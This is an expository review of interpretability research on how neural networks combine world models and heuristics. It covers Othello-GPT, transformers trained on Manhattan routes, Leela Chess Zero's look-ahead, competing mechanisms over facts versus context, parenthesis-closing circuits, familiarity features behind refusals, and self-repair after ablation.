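v is the probe's direction for "this square is mine" and α sets the strength of the edit. They then compared the model's top predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. Over 1,000 cases, the edited model averaged 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without the edit, counting both missed legal moves and predicted illegal ones. Li and colleagues had already got similar results with a more complicated edit, even for positions that no legal game can reach. The model can't have memorised moves for those positions, so this is strong evidence that it works out its predictions from a representation of the board.

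The result holds for more than one model design. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2 and LLaMA-2, and concluded that all of them learned the board layout.

### The rules beneath the board

The probes and edits do not explain how the model turns a list of moves into a board, or a board into legal moves. In 2024, researchers examined both steps and found many local rules.

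Working out which squares are empty is fairly easy, because a square stays occupied once someone has played there. Attention heads in the first layer pass along which squares players have used. Working out who owns each disc is harder, because a disc can change colour many times.

One neuron that helps with ownership is L1N421, neuron 421 in layer 1 (layers are numbered 0 to 7). When a player has just moved to A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, it shifts the model's estimate of who owns B4, C4 and D4 toward "yours". Here "yours" refers to the player who has just moved, since the other player is next. The rule is a reasonable guess because the new disc on A4 may have trapped the discs on B4 and C4 between it and one on D4.

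The team also traced part of the circuit behind this rule. An earlier neuron, L0N377, suppresses L1N421 by default. If B4 appears earlier in the list of moves, three attention heads switch L0N377 off, so L1N421 can fire.

The rule checks whether B4 and C4 are occupied but not whether the move captured them, so it sometimes fires wrongly when one of them still belongs to the player about to move. In those cases, the model takes more layers to reach the right answer. More generally, the team saw the representation of individual squares swing back and forth over the first five layers, as one would expect if many fallible rules were contributing.

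For the second step, the team listed 1,036 board patterns that make a move legal. Each consists of an empty square, a line of the opponent's discs next to it, and one of the player's own discs at the far end. The team then looked for neurons that fire when any of a group of patterns for the same move is present. They scored each neuron by F1, which combines precision P (how often a pattern is present when the neuron fires) with recall R (how often the neuron fires when a pattern is present):

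F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Across 60,000 positions, 610 neurons scored above 0.99. Such neurons in layers 4 to 6 alone covered 75.2% of the patterns. Coverage rose to 90.6% with a threshold of 0.9 and fewer restrictions on which neurons counted.

Ablation had a much weaker effect than these scores might suggest. Switching off a pattern neuron in layers 3 to 6 reduced the probability of its move by only 1.5% on average. Other components may push toward the same move, or the neuron may matter less than its pattern suggests. Switching off a pattern neuron in the last layer *raised* the probability of its move by 15% on average, so these neurons suppress legal moves. The team suspects that this evens out the predictions. In random games every legal move is equally likely, and a model that strongly favoured one of them would score badly.

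Some neurons respond mainly to how far the game has progressed, which is a useful cue because corners and edges are rarely legal moves early on. The team's best guess was that Othello-GPT is a bag of independent heuristics, though they could not rule out a single compact algorithm working alongside them.

Later work supports part of this account. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) used decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no questions, to search for rules automatically. Many neurons followed compact rules, and intervening on them changed the model's predictions in the expected way. But some computation was spread over many neurons and varied continuously, which is mild evidence against the idea that every neuron in the model follows a single readable rule.

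### Eight layers for sixty moves

A person following a game from a list of moves would keep a board and update it after each move. Othello-GPT can't do this for a whole game because a layer can use information from earlier moves only if a lower layer has already computed it. Suppose layer 5 finishes the board for move 29. That board can help with move 30 only in layer 6, and the result can help with move 31 only in layer 7, which is the last layer. Nanda and colleagues point out that updating the board this way would take one layer per move, and a game can have 60 moves.

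Nanda and colleagues found that Othello-GPT represents which discs each move flips, which is the information a step-by-step method would need. But the model doesn't have enough layers to apply sixty updates in turn. A commenter on the 2024 findings argued that it therefore has to estimate the board from partly worked-out information, and that fallible rules may be close to the best way to do so. If so, Othello-GPT is weak evidence that training favours heuristics when a step-by-step method is available.

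Another commenter questioned whether local rules and algorithms are alternatives. A program that checks for legal moves with a few nested loops becomes many small, separate checks when a computer runs all the iterations at once. The commenter suggested asking whether a short description could generate the whole list of rules. The 1,036 board patterns pass this test, because they all follow from one sentence in the rules of Othello. The neurons that detect them could be one algorithm laid out in parallel, much like the neurons that add numbers by rotation. L1N421 is harder to explain this way, because its rule does not apply to the same arrangement of discs elsewhere on the board.

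The model also seems to have more than one way to find legal moves. Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer at which the model had the whole board right with the first at which it had all the legal moves right. From about the middle of the game onwards, it sometimes got the moves right at an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common toward the end. A simpler cue may be enough by then, since most of the remaining empty squares are likely to be legal moves. But editing the model's internal representation of the board still changed its predictions late in the game, so it was still using that representation.

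### What counts as a world model

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, offer a definition that helps to sort out these findings. Let w be a state of the world and α(w) the input that the network receives from it. Let f₁ be the first part of the network, which turns the input into internal activity. That activity contains a world model if there are two simple functions, g and φ, such that

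g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

In Othello, w is the game so far and α(w) is the list of moves. The function φ gives the owner of each square, and g is the linear probe. If the equation holds, reading the board from the network's activity gives the same result as looking at the real board. In practice it holds only approximately.

The definition adds further conditions to exclude trivial cases:

| Condition | Meaning | Evidence in Othello-GPT |
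|---|---|---|
| Learned | No equally simple function can read the model directly from the input | Linear probes on an untrained network are only about 35% accurate |
| Emergent | No simple function can read it from the output | Different boards can have the same legal moves |
| Causal | The output depends on it in a predictable way | Editing the board changes the predicted moves |

The definition doesn't limit how the first part of the network builds the board or how the rest uses it, so a bag of heuristics could do both. "World model" describes what the activity in the middle of the network represents, while "heuristics" describes how the network computes it, so both terms can apply to Othello-GPT. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg also think many networks might combine a world model with miscellaneous heuristics. They cite Othello-GPT, which has an internal board but also uses brittle heuristics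 in its predictions.

The definition of a world model is deliberately modest, requiring a representation of the current state but no ability to work out what would happen after an action. A network can therefore have a world model without being able to plan.

### The map of Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) set a stricter standard based on behaviour in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. By their definition, a network recovers the world only if, after every route to every state, it allows exactly the continuations that are possible from that state. They trained transformers on routes through Manhattan, each written as a starting point, a destination and a series of compass directions. One model learned from shortest paths, another from shortest paths with simulated traffic delays, and a third from random walks. Nearly every turn the models predicted was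 legal.

Vafa and colleagues argue that this test is too easy. They imagine a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players drop discs until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, although it has no information about the board.

They therefore tested whether a model treats two routes to the same intersection, with the same destination, as equivalent. It should accept the same continuations after both. The random-walk model scored only 0.50 out of 1 on this "compression" test, and the others scored 0.10 or less. When the researchers drew the map implied by the random-walk model's routes, it contained streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over others. Correct routes with errors added at the same rate produced a much better map, so occasional errors did not seem to explain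 the result. A 1% chance of a random detour at each turn also cut the shortest-path model's share of valid routes from 99% to 69%. The researchers concluded that the models were "very far from recovering the true street map".

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internal activity of the same models and reached a different conclusion about the one trained on random walks. From its activity, they could identify 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy. To test whether the model used this information, they replaced its representation of the current intersection with that of another intersection next to the destination. In 93% of 200 test cases, the model then chose the move that led from the new position to the destination. When they inserted a random intersection instead, it did so in 8% of cases.

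They also found that the model represented the streets well, though imperfectly. When they activated one intersection and supplied a legal move, the correct next intersection gained the most activity in 77% of cases and was among the top five in 93%.

Beckmann and colleagues attribute the model's failures mainly to errors in tracking its position on this map. The representations of more than 4,500 intersections share a small part of the model's internal space, so they overlap. When a route is long and the destination is still far away, which was very rare in training, the signal for the current intersection weakens and the signal for a wrong one can become stronger. Intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar representations, so a small error often does no harm, but a larger one can produce an illegal turn.

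The compression test measured how well the model coped with long journeys as well as whether it recognised the same place. In all 146 pairs of routes that researchers examined, the model located both routes at the same correct intersection, including in 94 pairs that failed the test. Moving the destination farther away without changing the routes lowered the score from 0.98 to 0.17. When the researchers strengthened the signal for the correct position, the score rose from 0.52 to 0.69, which supports their explanation, although many failures remained.

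For the other two models, the internal evidence largely agrees with the behaviour:

| Training routes | Compression score (Vafa and colleagues) | Intersections identified with at least 90% accuracy (Beckmann and colleagues) | Street connections recovered by a probe (Beckmann and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 12.7% | 23.5% |
| Shortest paths with delays | 0.05 | 17.1% | 12.2% |
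| Random walks | 0.50 | 99.6% | 89.2% |

Training data seems to matter in Othello too. Othello-GPT did well on Vafa and colleagues' tests when trained on random games, but badly when trained on championship games. Random moves cover many more situations than expert play or efficient routes, so a narrow shortcut is less likely to be enough.

Even the random-walk model does not appear to plan its journeys. It combines the legal moves at its current intersection with what Beckmann and colleagues call a "goal compass", which favours moves toward the destination. When they removed the compass, the model still made legal moves but had great trouble reaching distant places. The compass is a heuristic, because heading toward a destination usually helps but doesn't guarantee a good route, and the model uses it together with an accurate map.

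### Looking ahead in chess

The best evidence for something closer to a plan comes from Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a separate search program. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network alone. The network receives a position, passes it through 15 layers once and outputs a probability for each legal move. They used about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not, because simple rules were less likely to be enough to solve them.

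In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, the square h4 should affect its choice of the first move. Jenner and colleagues tested this with activation patching. They slightly changed each puzzle's position so that the best move was different, then copied the network's activity for one square from the changed position into its run on the original. Copying the activity for the third move's destination in layer 10 reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the first move's destination and the changed square, had an average effect of 0.55.

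They also found an attention head that often carries information from the third move's destination back to the first move's. Blocking this one connection had a much larger effect than blocking the head's other 4,095 connections together. Other heads follow the way a knight, bishop or rook moves, and help work out what a piece could do after a future move. A probe predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained network.

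These results are good evidence of look-ahead, but only in positions that the researchers chose because they seemed to require it. The study did not show that Leela compares several lines of play, as a search program does. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) later found evidence that Leela processes alternative lines of play and information up to seven moves ahead, though this depends heavily on the position.

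Look-ahead also doesn't always decide the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move Leela would choose after each layer. In thousands of puzzles, Leela had the correct move at a middle layer but replaced it by the final output. The correct move was usually forcing, often part of a sacrifice, and its replacement tended to be quieter. Signs of look-ahead were still present in these positions, with somewhat smaller effects.

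The researchers suspected that a general preference for safe play was outweighing the look-ahead. They shifted the network's activity to make it less concerned with the opponent's threats, and it then solved 71.7% of these puzzles. With the same change, the network also solved about a third of the puzzles in a general set that no layer had solved, so the change didn't only restore answers the network had already found. Still, the experiment suggests that the output depends on both look-ahead and heuristics, and that a heuristic can outweigh the look-ahead even when the look-ahead is right.

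### Tests that could separate them

Many of these results fit both descriptions. Editing Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board shows that later layers use it, but a set of heuristics that read the board would respond to the edit the same way a general procedure would. Testing what the network carries over to new cases would be more informative. Researchers could remove every example of a particular capture in one corner of the board from the training games, while keeping examples of it elsewhere on the board. A general procedure should handle the missing case, while rules learned separately for each part of the board would probably fail.

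Another test is to study Othello-GPT's rare illegal predictions, as the 2024 team proposed. If these errors come from local rules that misfire together, they should cluster in unusual board positions. If the model instead represents the board accurately but sometimes fails to use that representation, strengthening it should correct the errors, as it partly did in the Manhattan case.

A network that relies on the current state should also make the same predictions regardless of how that state was reached. If it used heuristics based on recent moves, its predictions would depend on the order and choice of those moves. The compression test is designed to check this, but it needs continuations of equal difficulty. Othello boards that have the same legal moves now but different ones later are especially useful here. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*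 (2026) notes that studies have found Othello-GPT's world model to be fragile for such boards.

If Leela plans, blocking the pathway from the third move to the first should change its choice in a tactical puzzle, where the best move depends on later moves, and have little effect in a quiet position. Jenner and colleagues chose difficult puzzles, so their results do not establish how much look-ahead contributes to ordinary play.

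Researchers could also test the argument about depth by training a much deeper Othello network, or one that writes out the board after every move. If Othello-GPT relies on local rules because it has too few layers, these networks should develop something closer to step-by-step updating. If they still use local rules, that would be much stronger evidence that training itself favours heuristics.

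## What happens when mechanisms inside a model disagree?

In Leela's chess puzzles, a preference for safe moves sometimes outweighed a correct look-ahead. Researchers can follow this kind of conflict more closely in language models, where each mechanism's direct effect is an amount it adds to a word's logit.

### Votes of different sizes

Suppose that a model has to continue the text "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". One mechanism copies from the first sentence and adds 3.0 to the logit of "Google". Another recalls the fact and adds 2.2 to the logit of "Apple". If no other word has a realistic chance, then

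p(Google) = exp 3.0 / (exp 3.0 + exp 2.2) = 0.69

Now multiply the output of the recall mechanism by 1.5. It adds 3.3 to "Apple", and the probability of "Google" falls to 43%.

Logits therefore work like votes of different sizes. A mechanism can work properly and still be outvoted, and a modest change in its strength can reverse the result. Weakening the copying mechanism from 3.0 to 1.9 would also bring "Google" down to 43%, so we cannot tell from the output alone whether recall became stronger or copying weaker.

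### Facts against context

*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested 10,000 prompts of this kind on GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with about 120 million weights. The false word from the prompt beat the true one in 96% of cases, compared with about 70% in the much larger Pythia-6.9B.

To find out which heads decided the outcome, they compared what each head added to the two logits:

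Δ = amount added to the false word − amount added to the true word

A positive Δ favours the context, and a negative Δ favours the fact. A few heads in the second half of GPT-2 small had by far the largest values. Two of them, head 7 in layer 10 (L10H7) and head 10 in layer 11 (L11H10), supplied about 70% of the total push toward the fact.

These two heads attend to the false word in the prompt and lower its logit, without specifically raising the true word's logit. In the iPhone example, they would lower the logit of 3.0 and leave that of 2.2 unchanged. When Ortu and colleagues multiplied these heads' attention to the false word by 5, the share of factual answers rose from 4% to 50%. The same change to three heads in Pythia-6.9B raised it from 30% to 50%.

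In 2025, two groups at the University of Amsterdam reproduced the main findings on the original two models. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, also reworded the sentences in several ways, and boosting the heads increased factual answers with every rewording. Boosting randomly chosen heads in the same layers by moderate amounts mostly left the false word ranked first.

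However, the results were less general than they first appeared. In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Llama 3.1 8B and raised the share of factual answers only from 15% to 22%. Llama may spread the computation over more heads, or the method may miss the heads that matter. The method also does not explain why about half of the final logits for the two words appeared only in the last layer.

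The form of the prompt also mattered. When Dotsinski and colleagues replaced the repeated sentence with a question, "What company developed iPhone?", GPT-2 small gave the fact in 49.8% of cases, compared with 5% for the original form on a cleaned-up set of prompts. Changing the wording therefore did about as much as boosting the heads. Much of the context's advantage in the original experiment seems to have come from repeating a sentence almost word for word.

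Campregher and colleagues also found that the subject contained the true answer in 62% of the GPT-2 prompts. More than half of the GPT-2 prompts were about vehicles or electronics, and product names such as "Honda Aviator" include the maker's name. With the two heads boosted tenfold, the model gave the true answer for 71% of the prompts whose subject contained it, but for only 23% of the others. For 45% of the others, it gave neither the true word nor the false one. Boosting the heads appears to have helped GPT-2 mainly by making it copy a different word. In Pythia-6.9B, factual answers rose from about 30% to 40% even when the subject did not contain the answer, which is better evidence of recall.

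Campregher and colleagues then tested whether the heads selectively suppress false claims or suppress copying in general. They put the true statement in the prompt, so that copying would give the right answer. If the heads suppressed only falsehoods, boosting them should have done little harm. But GPT-2's share of correct answers fell below 90% with a fivefold boost and below 70% with a tenfold one. Pythia's share also fell below 70% with a tenfold boost, and its wrong answers were mostly words such as "the" or "also". This is strong evidence that the heads suppress copying in general rather than select between fact and context.

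Campregher and colleagues also found that a head's role can depend on the topic. In Pythia, L24H5 supports the copied word when the answer is a place, but supports the fact when it is a language. Its average Δ over all prompts is only 0.03, so the head would seem irrelevant to someone who looked only at averages.

The evidence therefore supports the idea that copying and recall compete, but not that developers have a general method for making a model favor recall over copying from its context. All these experiments also used base models, which have not had the further training that turns a model into a chatbot.

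### Recall as a sum

The iPhone example simplifies the recall mechanism. *Summing Up the Facts* found four kinds of contribution to Pythia-2.8b's answers to prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of".

| Part of the model | What it draws on | Words it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | "Colosseum" | Facts about the Colosseum, such as Italy and Rome |
| Relation heads | "country" | Many countries, such as Italy and Spain |
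| Mixed heads | Both | Italy in particular, along with other countries |
| Neurons at the last word | Mainly the relation | Many countries |

Italy wins because both the subject and the relation support it. Rome gets support mainly from the subject, and Spain mainly from the relation.

The subject heads' output does not depend on what the question is about. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still strongly promotes "basketball". This does little harm as long as the relation heads and neurons promote countries much more strongly.

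The researchers call such a process additive if it meets three conditions. Several components must each raise the right answer's logit, they must differ in which other answers they favour, and together they must favour the right answer even if some would produce a different one alone. The second condition excludes models whose components merely duplicate one another.

One example is a model that decides whether a number is divisible by 6. One circuit adds 1 to "yes" if the number is a multiple of 2, another adds 1 to "yes" if it is a multiple of 3, and "no" always gets 1.5. For 12, "yes" wins 2 to 1.5. For 8 or 9, "yes" loses 1 to 1.5. The sum gives the right answer although neither circuit tests for divisibility by 6.

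The researchers suggest that models learn this way because several shallow circuits need fewer successive steps than one deep circuit. Slightly raising the logits of wrong answers also does little harm if the right answer's logit is still much higher. This explanation is speculative, and the evidence comes from a small, handwritten set of prompts. The researchers also counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's ten highest logits, so the study is better evidence about what raises the right answer's logit than about what makes it the highest.

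### Closing parentheses

Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *Failure by Interference*, studied a task in which unreliable contributions can do more damage. In a line of code such as "print(str(str(247", the model has to close three parentheses. All seven models in the study, with 124 million to 7 billion weights, have separate tokens for one, two, three and four closing parentheses, so the task is a choice between four tokens.

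Prompts that required the same number of closing parentheses differed only in a three-digit number. Every model was perfect at closing one or two parentheses, but most did badly at three and four. All four GPT-2 models got 0% when they had to close four parentheses.

The researchers treated each attention head and neuron as a separate predictor. They computed its direct contribution to each of the four tokens and counted it as correct if it contributed most to the right one. Most of the accurate components were accurate for only one number of parentheses. In CodeLlama-7b, a model for writing code, 27 of the 1,024 heads were at least 70% accurate on exactly one version of the task, six on two versions, and one on all four.

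L30H0, the head that worked on all four versions, was almost 100% accurate, while CodeLlama as a whole averaged 96%. The head attends mainly to the first function name whose parenthesis is still open. The comparison slightly favours the head, because it only had to rank four tokens while the model had to choose from its whole vocabulary. Even so, the model contained a component that could solve the task better than the model did.

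Neurons are less flexible because each can only add or subtract a fixed pattern in varying amounts. Neuron 11 in layer 19 of CodeLlama subtracts its pattern when one parenthesis is needed, which raises the logit of ")". When four are needed, it adds the pattern, which raises "))))" but also ")))". Rai and colleagues call this "noisy promotion".

The researchers counted a component as promoting a token if it gave that token a logit at least half as large as its highest. By this standard, some components had high recall, meaning that they usually promoted the right token when it was needed, but none had high precision, because they all often promoted wrong tokens. The model adds up many such contributions to produce its answer, and the researchers argue that it makes mistakes when the unreliable ones outweigh the reliable ones.

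They then tested whether strengthening the reliable components would correct the errors. Their method, RASTEER, ranks components first by how many versions of the task they handle and then by F1, the combination of precision and recall used for the Othello neurons. It multiplies the outputs of the highest-ranked components by a factor between 1.1 and 2. The same components get the same boost on every prompt, so applying the method does not require knowing how many parentheses are missing.

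Boosting ten heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy from 0% to about 100% on both the three- and four-parenthesis versions of the task. With up to 60 heads boosted, every model reached about 100% on all versions, except GPT-2 small on four parentheses. Boosting neurons alone did little, especially in the smaller models.

Rai and colleagues also tried the method on arithmetic, with new rankings based on arithmetic problems. Boosting 30 heads had very uneven effects:

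| Model | Addition | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0% → 0% | 17.5% → 17.5% | 19.7% → 23.7% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 25.4% → 31.7% | 14.4% → 34.7% | 19.9% → 34.8% |
| Llama3-8B | 82.3% → 84.3% | 74.1% → 80.1% | 78.2% → 79.9% |

### What the gains show

RASTEER's success shows that a model can fail at a task even though it already contains most of what it needs to succeed. RASTEER didn't change the weights of the boosted heads, only the strength of their output. A general bias toward longer tokens would not explain the result, because the models remained almost perfect on one and two parentheses.

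The jump from 0% to 100% could come from a small change inside the model. The prompts were nearly identical, so the model probably made the same mistake by a similar margin each time. If the right token trails by 0.3 on every prompt, an extra 0.4 will correct all of them. In more varied code, the margins would differ and the same boost would correct fewer errors. Rai and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial prompts may exaggerate the method's effectiveness.

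The gains also do not prove that unreliable components caused the errors, because strengthening good heads could make up for a weak signal even if no other component was interfering with it. Silencing the unreliable components would test this more directly. Boosting the heads also changes the input to later layers, so the improvement may not come entirely from the heads' direct effect on the output.

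The method also does not identify one sound mechanism. In Pythia-6.9B, boosting either of two non-overlapping sets of four heads was enough to reach about 100%. In GPT-2 small, the method failed on four parentheses even though the model's heads looked about as reliable as those of GPT-2 medium. The researchers could not explain why.

Boosting parts of a model that matter for a task can even lower its accuracy. GPT-2 medium reached about 100% on four parentheses with ten heads boosted. When Rai and colleagues also boosted five heads that pass information between earlier words, accuracy fell to 4%. Those five heads are part of the task's circuit but do not write directly to the answer, so boosting their output can disturb the components that depend on it.

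Boosting heads did little harm to ordinary programming. With 20 heads boosted, CodeLlama's score on HumanEval, a standard programming test, fell from 30.5% to 29.9%, while Llama2-7b's rose from 11.6% to 17.1%. Boosting up to 60 heads reduced the scores of CodeLlama and Pythia by 1 to 1.5 percentage points. The evidence supports using RASTEER to repair a known, narrow error, but it does not show that developers could make a model more reliable in general by boosting its best parts.

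### Familiar names and refusals

Mechanisms can also conflict over whether to answer. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Claude declines to answer by default, because features that lead to a reply such as "I apologize, but I cannot find a definitive record" are active unless something suppresses them. When a question mentions a familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, "known entity" features suppress the refusal and Claude answers. An unfamiliar name, such as Michael Batkin, does not activate the "known entity" features strongly enough to suppress the refusal, so Claude declines.

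One mechanism can win either by outweighing another when their effects on the output are added up, or by weakening it before then. In the Batkin case, features related to sport promote the name of a sport, but the refusal features outweigh them. In the Jordan case, the familiar-name signal acts earlier, by weakening the refusal features.

The researchers tested this by activating the known-answer features on the question about Batkin. The model then made up an answer, often that Batkin plays chess.

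The same thing can happen without any intervention, because a model can recognise a name without having learned the requested fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper he did not write. The familiar-name features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and suppressing them enough made the model refuse. This kind of hallucination comes from a heuristic that is usually right, since a model that recognises a name has often learned something about the person.

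In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues had already found similar signals in Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1. They sorted basketball players, films, cities and songs by whether the model could correctly recall facts about them. Some features were active almost only for known ones and others almost only for unknown ones, across all four categories. For example, one feature responded to the made-up film "20 Angry Men" but not to "12 Angry Men".

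Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refuse almost every test question about unknown entities. It could also make the model refuse a question about a well-known basketball player. Removing the feature's direction from the weights greatly reduced refusals. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

Ferrando and colleagues had identified these features in the base model, so chat training seems to have connected an existing familiarity signal to a new behaviour, refusal. The unknown-entity signal also reduced attention to the name in the later heads that normally retrieve facts about it. It can therefore weaken recall as well as encourage refusal.

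Ferrando and colleagues added signals about twice the size of the whole residual stream, and the Anthropic researchers needed activations much stronger than natural ones. In the Jordan case, activating the unfamiliar-name features was still not enough to cause a refusal. The experiments show that familiarity can influence whether a model answers, but they are weaker evidence of how much it does in ordinary use. Anthropic also warns that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

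### How many circuits does a task have?

These studies look for competing mechanisms within a task, but the usual way of finding a circuit can hide them. Researchers score how much each connection matters on each example of a task, average the scores, and keep the connections with the highest averages. This procedure always produces one circuit, even if the model handles different examples in different ways.

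Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested the procedure by mixing two unrelated tasks, addition and object tracking. In the object-tracking task, the model had to name what box D holds after being told, for example, that a key is in box D and a rose is in box C. They found circuits for each task separately and for an equal mixture of the two, each time keeping 5% of the connections in Llama-3.1-8B, and measured each circuit's faithfulness on both tasks.

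| Examples used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The addition circuit and the box circuit each fail on the other task's examples, so the model seems to handle the two tasks differently. Yet the circuit from the mixture is faithful to both tasks, because it is mostly the two separate circuits joined together. Of its connections, 28% appear in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit, and 2% in neither.

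High faithfulness cannot prove that a task has a single mechanism. If a circuit contains one mechanism for some examples and another for the rest, each example still has the parts it needs, and the circuit's faithfulness score stays high. So the arithmetic circuit that Nikankin and colleagues found could contain several methods even though it is highly faithful.

Averaging can also hide a rare mechanism. Suppose a connection scores 0.5 on a tenth of the examples and 0 on the rest. Its average is 0.05, so it ranks below a connection that scores 0.1 on every example. The procedure may leave out the first connection even though some answers depend on it, and the circuit can still look faithful on average.

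The researchers next looked for different mechanisms within a single task. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the complexity, the sentence structure or the subject matter. Besides addition and boxes, the tasks included continuing a repeated sequence and completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on related variants of the same task. A circuit failed to transfer if its faithfulness fell short of the other variant's own circuit by more than the measurement noise. Across three models, this gave 136 pairs:

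| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing sentences with names | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Tracking objects in boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All tasks | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred are the best evidence that a model uses different mechanisms for one task. The 86 pairs in which only one circuit transferred are harder to interpret. In Llama, a circuit for adding three numbers also worked for two, but a circuit for adding two did not work for three. The model may use the same method in both cases, with additional parts for the third number, or it may use partly different mechanisms.

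The overall figures mostly reflect one task, since 101 of the 136 pairs come from the box problems. Many variants of the box problems differ only in which object the question asks about. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on questions about that object but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Circuits for neighbouring positions shared more connections and transferred better. This looks more like a gradual change along the list than a separate mechanism for every position.

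Rai and colleagues propose grouping examples for which similar connections matter, without using labels for the individual examples, and then finding a circuit for each group. Their method separated unrelated tasks perfectly. It also largely separated the variants in the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred, although the researchers specified the number of groups. In four of those seven pairs, the resulting circuits clearly worked on different variants. For the remaining 129 pairs, the groups were not consistently more informative than random ones, so the method can suggest where to look for separate mechanisms but cannot yet establish how many there are.

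## Why can a network lose a component and still answer correctly?

Researchers often remove a component that seems important and find that the model's answer barely changes. We would expect this if a network consists of many parallel heuristics, since the remaining ones could still produce the answer. But the answer can also stay the same for other reasons, and researchers need a task they understand in detail to tell which explanation is right.

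### Who gets the drink

The best-studied task is completing a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Researchers call it indirect object identification because the right name, "Mary", is the indirect object. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how GPT-2 small does it. The model gave the right name a higher logit than the other name in 99.3% of examples, and the right name's average lead across all examples was 3.56.

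Their circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some of these heads detect that "John" has appeared twice. Others carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it steers attention away from "John". Three "name movers" then attend mainly to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Two "negative name movers", L10H7 and L11H10, also attend to "Mary" but lower its logit. The same two heads lowered the logit of the false word in Ortu and colleagues' experiments on facts and context.

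To check that they had found every name mover, Wang and colleagues ablated all three at once. They replaced each head's output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. The right name's lead fell by only 5%, because other heads began copying "Mary" to the output. The researchers called the eight with the largest effect "backup name movers". Before the ablation, four had already behaved much like name movers, while the others had copied both names or favoured the wrong one.

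The faithfulness score could not have revealed these backups. A simpler circuit without them was about as faithful as the full one, since they add little while the name movers are working. Wang and colleagues therefore proposed a test of completeness, which removes the same heads K from the circuit C and from the whole model M and compares the average lead F that remains:

incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

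The circuit did well for random choices of K, but a targeted search found sets of heads for which the two leads differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original lead. Even this detailed circuit therefore leaves out much of what the model can do when damaged.

### Measuring self-repair

A component's direct effect is the amount its own output adds to a logit. If nothing else changed, ablating the component would lower the logit by exactly that amount. The logit often falls by less, because later parts of the network respond to the ablation. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure this response as

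self-repair = change in the logit − change in the component's direct effect

Suppose that head A adds 2.0 to Mary's lead over John, and that ablating it has these effects:

| Source | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | +2.0 | 0 | −2.0 |
| Head B, which also copies names | +0.1 | +0.9 | +0.8 |
| Head C, which suppresses names | −0.5 | −0.1 | +0.4 |
| Everything else | +1.9 | +1.9 | 0 |
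| Rescaling of the final vector | 0 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Mary's lead | 3.5 | 2.9 | −0.6 |

The lead falls by 0.6 instead of 2.0, so self-repair is −0.6 − (−2.0) = 1.4. Only the 0.8 from head B is evidence of another mechanism that can produce the answer "Mary". Head C was already reducing the lead and now reduces it less, and rescaling only enlarges what is left. An experimenter who saw only the fall from 3.5 to 2.9 might wrongly attribute the whole 1.4 to redundancy.

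### How much networks repair

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a language model with 7 billion weights on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. When they did this at the middle layers, later layers made up for about 70% of the resulting drop in the preferred word's logit.

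Wang and colleagues suggested that backups come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. But the Hydra study found backups in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training itself sometimes breaks components, which would reward networks that can do without them.

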